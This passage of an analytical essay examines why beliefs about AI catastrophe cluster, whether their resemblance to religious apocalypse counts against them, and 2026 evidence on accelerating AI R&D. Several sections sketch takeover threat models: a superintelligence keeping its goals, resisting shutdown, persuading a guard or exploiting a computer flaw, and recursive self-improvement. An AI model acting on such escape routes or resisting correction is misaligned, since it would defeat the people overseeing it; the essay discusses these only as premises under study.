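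So people can pair "soon" with "severe" without any theory of machine intelligence. The study is less informative about AI, because its technological category combined AI with disinformation and only about 280 people would have received it. Respondents also meant different things by the end of the world. Billet told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people mean human extinction, some a collapse of civilisation, and others a transformation that may lead to a utopia.

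The results for nonreligious people fit poorly with the idea that beliefs about AI are inherited from religion. Of the six groups, nonreligious people were the least inclined to think the end is near, and they scored very low on divine causation and on the idea that the end would be good. They resembled the other groups only in thinking that humans could cause a catastrophe. People who fear AI generally don't expect God to cause the disaster or anything good to come of it, so in those respects they resemble ordinary secular Americans, but they differ in thinking it may be close. Readers of LessWrong are mostly nonreligious too, yet their sense that the end is near can't simply be what remains when a person gives up religion, because other nonreligious people have less of it than believers do.

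A defender of the inherited-story explanation could answer that some unbelievers absorbed the story in childhood and kept its structure. That may be true, but Billet's nonreligious group presumably included both people who had left a church and people who had never belonged to one. The explanation predicts a difference between the two, and a survey could easily ask respondents whether they had ever belonged to a church.

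Transhumanists provide another test because they are the people most exposed to the whole package of beliefs. Hughes reports that only a minority of them expected a Singularity by 2050, citing a 2008 source from their own association but giving no exact share. The contrast he draws with singularitarians is partly circular, since people who expect a Singularity soon are the ones likely to call themselves singularitarians. Even so, his report is evidence against treating transhumanism as a single inherited story that includes an imminent end as a standard part.

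Hughes also shows that singularitarians who agreed on the date held different views of the risk. Hugo de Garis expected runaway machines, Kurzweil expected an end to hunger, and most others were somewhere in between. This is what we would expect if logical support linked the beliefs, because an early date implies danger only for someone who also thinks the machines will be hard to control.

### What does the community add?

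*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton, is the most detailed account of the people who worry about AI. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied four places where this happens: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

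Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group and reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The student chooses a career that will reduce risks from AI, takes a job building language models and spends the evenings reading research on the community's forums. This path combines the kind of conversation Berger describes with costly commitment. The student's friends, reading and salary come to depend on the same beliefs, and Ahmed and colleagues call the community's social and intellectual practices "mutually reinforcing". *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the danger of a monoculture, in which a close network relies on trust and reputation and has too few outsiders to challenge its claims.

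The same student could also illustrate other explanations, having already been looking for like-minded people (selection) and then read a book of arguments (information and perhaps logic). Ahmed and colleagues deliberately studied only this community, so their study can't show that it binds its members more tightly than other fields do. Sociologists developed the idea of an epistemic culture by watching physicists and molecular biologists, who also have specialised language, prizes and careers that depend on being right. The community isn't sealed off, either. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI* (2026), which maps co-authorship in AI safety, finds some people with mixed credentials who connect universities to companies.

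There is some direct evidence of selection. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard. Before the event, audience members put the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5 percent on average. AI researchers had given an average of 16.2 percent in a 2023 survey. Nothing said at the event could have caused this gap. The questions differed slightly and AI had advanced between the surveys, but people who attend an event about AI risk are probably more worried than most to begin with. Some of them may have learned to worry in a student group, in which case a community had influenced their beliefs before the event.

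Shared information can also produce similar answers without a community. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers a survey question about that risk. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Almost all the models also gave loss of control as the most likely cause. Language models face no social or career pressure to agree, but these models learned from much of the same text, including a great deal written by the AI safety community, and developers train them in similar ways. The result therefore shows only that agreement doesn't require a community.

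Among humans, shared information explains less. Kauk notes that superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and experts in the field differ about tenfold in their estimates of the risk, though both can read the same papers. Koçak and colleagues describe an earlier project in which opposing experts spent months examining one another's arguments and hardly converged. If they had disagreed because they didn't know the other side's evidence, their views should have converged more.

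News does change what the community talks about. *From paperclips to bombs*, an analysis of writing about AI risk, finds that the discussion turned towards more tangible dangers after the release of ChatGPT. Most authors wrote about the whole range of risks rather than splitting into camps. People who were repeating an old story would have had less reason to change the subject. But this result can't show whether members were reacting to the news itself or to one another, because people in a close community would do both.

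### Sceptics and optimists cluster too

Field's "tool" cluster is as much a package as the "agent" cluster, so an explanation that works only for people who fear AI is at best incomplete. Campbell's idea of the cultic milieu does not account for the clusters in Field's sample, because they formed without a shared sense of being deviant. Neither view belonged to outsiders, since 43 percent thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 51 percent expected self-preservation drives to emerge. The cultic milieu is still a good explanation of why the Extropians discussed uploading and the abolition of the state on the same mailing list, but a weaker one for AI experts now.

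The inherited story, by contrast, is too easy to apply. A determined historian could also trace the belief that machines will always be tools to a religious source, the doctrine that only humans have souls, which Turing had to answer. If both packages of belief have religious origins, those origins don't explain why one engineer accepts one and her colleague accepts the other.

Berger's explanation applies equally well to both sides, and Field's figures on vocabulary fit it, since each group knows the language of the people it talks to. Of the respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" well (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent thought that people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others. Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. But the most worried respondents were slightly less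 familiar with standard machine learning concepts, so a sceptic could say that worry comes from not knowing how the systems work. People may also learn the terms because they are already worried, and knowing a term is different from accepting an argument. Only 21 percent knew "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival, but about half accepted a version of it when Field put it in plain words.

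Sceptics have commitments as well. Respondents who worked in industry were the most likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, averaging 3.57 out of 5, against 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for safety researchers. An engineer whose salary depends on selling AI has a reason to think it safe, just as a safety researcher has a reason to think it dangerous. Yet the industry group also disagreed most strongly with the statement that safety work wastes time, which they might be expected to endorse if they were simply defending their employers' products. Critics who focus on AI's present harms are another group. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes safety and ethics researchers as working in silos, sharing terms such as "alignment" but differing in motivation and scope.

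Optimists' beliefs come in two packages. LeCun combines gradual progress with low risk, and ten speakers in the podcast study argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Kurzweil combines an early date with a good outcome. Logical support between beliefs can explain both packages, because the two men start from different premises about the date and each has his own reasons for thinking people will stay safe. It can't explain why they started from those premises, but upbringing, company or career might help explain that.

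### A study that could separate the explanations

Field, Billet and Ahmed each studied people at one point in time, after their beliefs had formed. A better study would start before beliefs form and survey the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel already surveys experts repeatedly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such methods, warns that expert surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, and that answers change with the wording of the question. A panel of established experts also can't show what its members believed before they joined.

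An AI safety fellowship with too many good applicants could solve the problem of self-selection by choosing among them by lottery, since winners and losers would both have chosen to apply. If applicants already paired short timelines with high risk, the fellowship could not have caused the pairing. If the pairing became stronger only among the winners, the fellowship would be responsible for the change. The organisers could also send half of the losers the same readings without the meetings, to find out whether the readings or the company of other fellows had strengthened the pairing.

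The researchers would ask everyone when they expect superintelligence and how great the risk would be *if* someone built it, so that an earlier date would not automatically raise the risk estimate. They could also show a random half of the participants evidence that progress is slower than expected. If logic connects the two beliefs, those participants should lower their risk estimates as they move their expected dates later, mostly if they think that control takes time. Questions about childhood religion, uploading and cryonics would test the explanations based on an inherited story and a cultic milieu. The commitment explanation would take longer to test, because the researchers would have to wait until some participants had taken jobs in the field and then see who changed their minds after a failed forecast.

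The design needs a counterpart for sceptics, and new engineers at AI companies would be suitable subjects. Researchers can't assign those jobs at random, but they could question the engineers before their first day and again two years later to see whether they arrived thinking of AI as a controllable tool or learned to think so at work.

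## Does resemblance to religion make an AI forecast less likely to be true?

Knowing why someone believes a forecast does not settle whether it is true. Many critics still count the resemblance to religion as evidence against AI forecasts, usually by appealing to history. People have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years, and every prediction whose date has passed was wrong. These critics argue that forecasts of AI catastrophe are the same kind of prediction and so deserve little trust.

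*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022 by an undergraduate in philosophy and religious studies, compares the track records behind predictions made by some American evangelicals, climate scientists and AI researchers. The evangelicals rely on the Bible, which has a poor record as a source of predictions. Climate scientists have a good record. The essay cites a review of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000, all of which correctly projected warming and ten of which also got the rate about right. It places AI researchers closer to the evangelicals. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported that most people in the field were disappointed with its first 25 years, and Japan's Fifth Generation project ended quietly in 1992 after the government had spent $850 million on it.

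The author concludes that Ord was wrong to put the risk from AI at one in ten and the risk from climate change at one in a thousand, and that effective altruists should give climate change priority. The conclusion is cautious. The author is 95 percent confident that AI forecasts parallel religious stories and that this should count against them to some degree, but does not know how much. The author also has a separate worry about AI, that companies are handing decisions to algorithms that maximise profit.

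### Which predictions belong together?

The argument from failed prophecies depends on the choice of a reference class, the group of past cases whose success rate someone uses to judge a new one. A forecast of AI catastrophe belongs to many such groups. It is a prediction of the end of the world, and none of those has come true. It is also a warning by technical experts about their own technology, and some of those were right, as when Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned that careless use could breed resistant bacteria. It is also a prediction that a more capable group will displace a less capable one, which has happened many times. A critic who chooses failed prophecies as the reference class because the AI forecast resembles them has assumed that the resemblance matters more than the differences, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

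The essay avoids some of this difficulty by stating two criteria: a method that tends to find the truth and a record of accurate predictions. Forum readers challenged the second. One, who had worked on climate for almost ten years, replied that climate scientists had been right about intermediate matters such as warming, and that AI forecasters had intermediate successes too. Another listed recent cases in which forecasters had been too cautious, including a Google program's 2016 victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol. The essay's author had not known of these predictions and agreed that they made AI risk somewhat more credible.

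A good theory can support a prediction before there is any track record, so a critic of AI forecasts has to examine the theory behind them as well as the record. A third reader raised the case of 1824, when a scientist first proposed the greenhouse effect and nobody had yet observed any warming. Anyone judging by track record alone would have had to treat warnings about it as prophecy.

The author's best reply is that climate change is a process, whereas religious apocalypses and AI takeovers are sudden events that break with history. This is a fair description of Vinge's Singularity, but the argument for AI risk doesn't depend on a sudden event, because people could lose control by handing over one decision at a time. The author describes something similar in the essay's discussion of companies and their algorithms.

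Early AI researchers promised capable machines too soon. Their record is a good reason to distrust early dates for the arrival of such machines, but it isn't evidence about whether the machines would be safe. A prediction can also come true after similar ones have failed.

### What can survival show?

Every prediction of human extinction has failed, but this record is less damning than it sounds, because if one had come true, nobody would be here to count it. The essay makes this point at the outset. The record reflects an observer selection effect, because the evidence people can have depends on their being alive to collect it.

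The effect does not explain why most religious predictions have failed, because most of the predicted events would have left witnesses. If Lindsey had been right, the people who missed the Rapture would have noticed the disappearances and then lived under the Antichrist. The failure of his timetable is therefore ordinary evidence against his way of reading the Bible.

The risk of extinction itself is harder to infer from survival. Suppose there are two kinds of planet: safe ones, where the chance of extinction is 1 percent per century, and dangerous ones, where it is 50 percent. After ten centuries, about 90 percent of the safe planets still have inhabitants, but only about one in a thousand of the dangerous ones do. If the galaxy began with equal numbers of both, anyone alive after ten centuries should be very confident of living on a safe planet. But suppose there is only one planet, and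 its inhabitants don't know which kind it is. Some philosophers say that survival is still strong evidence of safety, since it was so unlikely on a dangerous planet. Others say that it is no evidence either way, because anyone able to ask the question must have survived.

Readers of the essay also discussed a related problem, the "anthropic shadow". People can't have a disaster in their past that would have killed everyone, so they may underestimate the danger if they judge it from their own history. The author replied that this matters most for risks with a history of close calls, such as nuclear war, and that AI had developed slowly because it was difficult, not because it had nearly killed everyone.

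The dispute among philosophers makes little difference for AI. No past century contained a superintelligence, so we can learn very little from humanity's survival so far about how dangerous one would be.

### When does a belief's origin count against it?

The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists accept the structure because they have confirmed it in other ways. Rejecting it because of the daydream would be an example of the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim false because of its origin rather than the evidence for it. A critic who dismisses the AI risk argument because Christians once expected the Last Judgement makes the same mistake.

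The origin of a belief can still matter to whether it is justified. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees may well be right, but its reading is no reason to think the room is at 20 degrees. Philosophers call an argument that a belief is unreliable in this way a debunking argument. The critic has to show that people would hold the belief whether or not it were true, and that they have no other evidence that does depend on its truth. Even then, the critic has only removed a reason for believing the forecast and has not given evidence that it is false.

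Critics can reasonably target Kurzweil's expectation that computers will bring back the dead, because grieving people would be drawn to the idea whether or not it was feasible, and nobody has come close to doing it. But Kurzweil also argues that a person is a pattern that a machine could copy, and critics have to answer that argument separately.

Fear of AI is harder to debunk, because some people's views have changed as AI has improved. In 2008 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told *IEEE Spectrum* that he doubted the Singularity would happen in the next couple of centuries. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Hofstadter was later more impressed by the language model GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities, but said he was terrified of how powerful such systems would become. Hofstadter's upbringing had not changed in the meantime, and presumably neither had his knowledge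 that he would die. His change of mind is weak evidence, because it is only one case and other people may have influenced him. But anyone who dismisses the belief as an inherited story has to explain why it can change when new software appears.

Sceptics' beliefs also have to respond to evidence. If someone would deny that machines can match people no matter what the machines did, their denial isn't evidence that machines can't.

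### How far should resemblance lower the probability?

Even when resemblance to religion doesn't refute a forecast, it may be a reason to believe it a little less. How much less depends on how often true and false forecasts resemble religious ones. Suppose that a person, before considering the resemblance, gives a forecast a 10 percent chance of being true. Suppose also that 80 percent of false forecasts of this kind look religious, and 60 percent of true ones do. Among 1,000 such forecasts, 100 would be true and 900 false. Sixty of the true ones and 720 of the false ones would look religious, so the chance that a religious-looking forecast is true is

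60 / (60 + 720) ≈ 7.7 percent.

If the resemblance were equally common among true and false forecasts, the probability that the forecast is true would stay at 10 percent, however striking the resemblance. To lower that probability to 1 percent, the resemblance would have to be eleven times as common among false forecasts as among true ones, for example appearing in 80 percent of false forecasts and about 7 percent of true ones.

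These rates are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones, because historians have no collection of correct forecasts of human extinction to compare with the failures. But part of the answer follows from logic. Any true forecast of extinction has to say that everyone will die and that the present order will end, so these features can't be a reason to doubt one, although the size of the claim may be a reason to start from a low probability. A forecast is more doubtful if it includes features a true one wouldn't need, such as a special escape for believers or the return of the dead. Kurzweil's forecast includes the return of the dead, while Yudkowsky and Soares's includes neither.

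People can also easily count the same evidence twice. Someone who arrived at 10 percent partly by considering failed prophecies should not lower that estimate again for the same reason.

An AI forecast's resemblance to religion matters mainly as a sign of careless reasoning, so it matters less to someone who can examine the reasoning. A shopkeeper may suspect a banknote because the customer seems nervous, but once she has seen the watermark, the customer's nervousness is very little evidence of a forgery. Most people can't check arguments about AI as easily as a watermark, so they may reasonably keep some of their suspicion.

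### Is the prediction unfalsifiable?

In a 2023 essay, Andreessen compared believers in AI risk to a millenarian cult. He asked what testable hypothesis they had, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that danger was getting close. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* makes a similar charge, that theories of the Singularity are necessarily unfalsifiable.

A claim is falsifiable if some observation could count against it. The claim that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence is falsifiable, since it would be false if someone built one and people went on living. But if it were true, nobody would survive to confirm it. Andreessen is right that this is an awkward position, because people who take the forecast seriously want nobody to run the decisive test.

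The premises are easier to test than the conclusion. Researchers can train a system towards one goal and see whether it learns another, or test whether it resists being switched off. The results may not carry over to a much more capable machine, but a long run of systems that reliably did what their builders intended would be a reason to worry less. In the podcast debates that Koçak and colleagues analysed, opposing speakers rarely disagreed about present facts. Each side could therefore accept today's evidence without changing its mind, which may be why each finds the other impossible to refute.

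A date also makes a forecast testable. Vinge (2010) stood by his 1993 statement that he would be surprised if the Singularity came after 2030, though he acknowledged that a catastrophe might come first. If 2031 arrives without greater-than-human intelligence or a catastrophe, readers can count the forecast as wrong.

Andreessen's complaint is fair against a forecaster who gives no date and names nothing that would change his mind, or who sets a new date each time the old one passes. Such a forecaster could keep expecting superintelligence however long it failed to arrive. But the title of Andreessen's own essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", is also a forecast without a date.

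### Does belief in the Singularity rest on faith?

In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (2011), Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute make the more philosophical charge that believers in the Singularity are fideists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines fideism as the view that faith is independent of reason or even opposed to it.

The Bringsjords allow three bases for belief in things both "weighty" and "unseen", such as God or a Singularity within the next century. A rationalist requires a proof, or at least a very clear argument. An empiricist requires direct perception of the thing. A fideist believes without evidence, or even against it. The Bringsjords reject the abstract arguments for the Singularity, and they think perception counts against it because a sharp toddler "makes a mockery" of any machine that tries to use language. They conclude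 that only fideism is left, and that it has no place in science or engineering.

Most reasonable beliefs about the future fail this test. A doctor who expects that some of today's teenage smokers will die of lung cancer has no proof and can't perceive future deaths. She reasons from past cases to a probable conclusion. The Bringsjords could broaden "argument" to include this kind of reasoning, but then believers in the Singularity could offer such arguments too, and the dispute would be about how good those arguments are. Vinge similarly replied that pure rationalism is of little use outside mathematics, and that planners have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each.

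A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Charlie Stross* also raised a simpler objection. The Bringsjords set out to rebut arguments for the Singularity, so they knew that believers had arguments. Someone who believes something because of a bad argument is mistaken, but is not relying on faith.

Machines now hold long conversations, translate and write essays better than any small child can. If the toddler's superiority over machines counted against the Singularity in 2011, the loss of that superiority should count in its favour. In a later version, the Bringsjords said that the Singularity might still come and that its believers would be fideists whatever happened. Their charge of fideism is therefore about how people ought to form beliefs and is not evidence about whether the forecast is true.

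### Which premises does the religious reading touch?

If a scholar shows that supporters of the AI risk argument think in religious patterns, readers have more reason to check some of its four premises than others.

| Part of the forecast | What religious habits of thought might distort | What evidence would help |
|---|---|---|
| People can build a superintelligence | The expected date, if hope or dread brings it forward | Measurements of AI progress |
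| Its goals may differ from those its builders intended | Confidence that a higher mind must be a good one | Experiments on what trained systems pursue |
| It would keep its goals, and people could not stop it | The machine's imagined power, if people picture it as almighty | Detailed studies of what it could do and how people might contain it |
| Many goals are easier to reach if people are powerless or dead | Very little | Analysis of particular goals, and experiments |
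| Uploading, resurrection and an intelligent universe (not needed for the argument) | Most of the hope | Advances in neuroscience and physics |

The religious reading helps the people who are worried on the second premise, that a superintelligence would not automatically be benevolent. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that the argument requires this premise, and contrasts it with a tradition going back to Kant in which more rational beings also understand better what is right. Believers in a wise and loving God have an obvious model for a mind that is both supreme and good, so an inherited religious picture, if it has misled anyone here, may have misled the optimists.

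Suspicion seems most useful when applied to the third premise. A forecaster who says that a superintelligence would find a way round any obstacle is treating it as almost omnipotent, and a reader should ask what it would actually do. It might persuade a guard or find a flaw in a computer system, and experts can judge whether such steps are plausible. It could not break the laws of physics, and it might have to wait for factories, experiments and deliveries. Müller raises an older version of the problem when he asks whether anyone can know "the ways of the omniscient".

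Some serious objections to these forecasts don't depend on any resemblance to religion. Müller notes that Kurzweil and Bostrom seem to place every mind on a single scale of intelligence. If minds are good at different things in ways that no scale can capture, "far more intelligent than people" is a vaguer phrase than it seems, which would complicate the first premise. A machine could still be dangerous if it was better than people at the particular tasks that give someone power, such as research, persuasion and planning.

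Müller also shows that a person can accept the comparison with religion and still take the risk seriously. He finds "clear religious undertones" in talk of omniscient beings and immortality, but he thinks discussing the Singularity is justified even for people who consider it very unlikely, because the impact would be so great.

### The sceptics' forecasts and the evidence of 2026

Evidence has accumulated fastest on the first premise, and sceptics have made forecasts about it too. Geraci wrote that most contributors to *IEEE Spectrum*'s 2008 special report thought a computer could in principle equal the human brain, but "almost uniformly" put this centuries away at the earliest. His summary is too strong. In *The Singularity*, an abridged text of the report, Hofstadter comes closest to the view Geraci describes. The roboticist Rodney Brooks strongly suspected only that a truly intelligent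 machine would not arrive before 2030. Jeff Hawkins, who founded Palm Computing, thought people would build machines more intelligent than themselves, perhaps quickly, but he ruled out runaway growth in intelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker saw "not the slightest reason" to believe in a coming Singularity and gave no date for human-level machines.

Some contributors described abilities that would impress them. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi proposed showing a machine a picture and asking for a short description of what was going on in it. No program came close to doing this, they wrote, and they called image understanding one of the great unsolved problems of AI. Ordinary chatbots now do it in seconds. Koch and Tononi had meant it as a test of consciousness, and few people would accept it as one today, but they were right that it was hard. Brooks listed four abilities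 that a machine with general intelligence would need:

- the object recognition of a two-year-old;
- the language of a four-year-old;
- the manual dexterity of a six-year-old;
- the social understanding of an eight-year-old.

He thought achieving all four might take ten years or a hundred. Machines have mastered language, but manual dexterity has proved much harder.

Long forecasts remained common for years. The science writer Michael Shermer (2012) compared futurists with religious diviners and wished that one of them would, for once, predict something for the year 2525. He thought AI was centuries away from matching human intelligence. The economist Robin Hanson, who had written one of the two favourable essays in 2008, still expected human-level AI to take about a century if engineers copied the brain, and two to four centuries if they did not (IEEE Spectrum, *Human-Level AI Is Right Around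 the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away*, 2017).

Shermer's reasoning shows how such an estimate could go wrong. He argued that scientists were nowhere near reproducing a human mind, because they had mapped a roundworm's whole nervous system and still didn't know how the worm "thinks". He was right about the worm, but engineers have since built machines that write and reason without first learning how brains do it, much as they had built aeroplanes without copying birds.

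By late 2026 the question had become how fast AI was speeding up its own development. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks that late summer and autumn, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. On a combined benchmark score, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

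Outsiders can't fully check these estimates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) stressed that METR had no decisive evidence of the cause of the acceleration. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported from METR's tests of public models that the abilities useful for AI research were growing quickly and getting harder to measure.

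This evidence supports the first premise and counts heavily against forecasts that put human-level machines centuries away. It also gives some support to Good's idea that machines could help design better machines, but it does not yet show an intelligence explosion. A twofold increase in speed could be the start of runaway improvement or a one-time gain, depending on whether the remaining problems get harder faster than the researchers' tools improve. Faster progress on well-specified tasks also has no bearing on whether the dead will return or the universe will wake up.

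Rapid AI progress also doesn't show that the machines will be dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, although it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks that if recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems keep making better AI systems, comes that quickly, it will probably kill everyone. METR's figures bear on how soon RSI might happen. Mowshowitz's conclusion also depends on premises about the machines' goals and whether people could stop them, which a measurement of speed can't establish.
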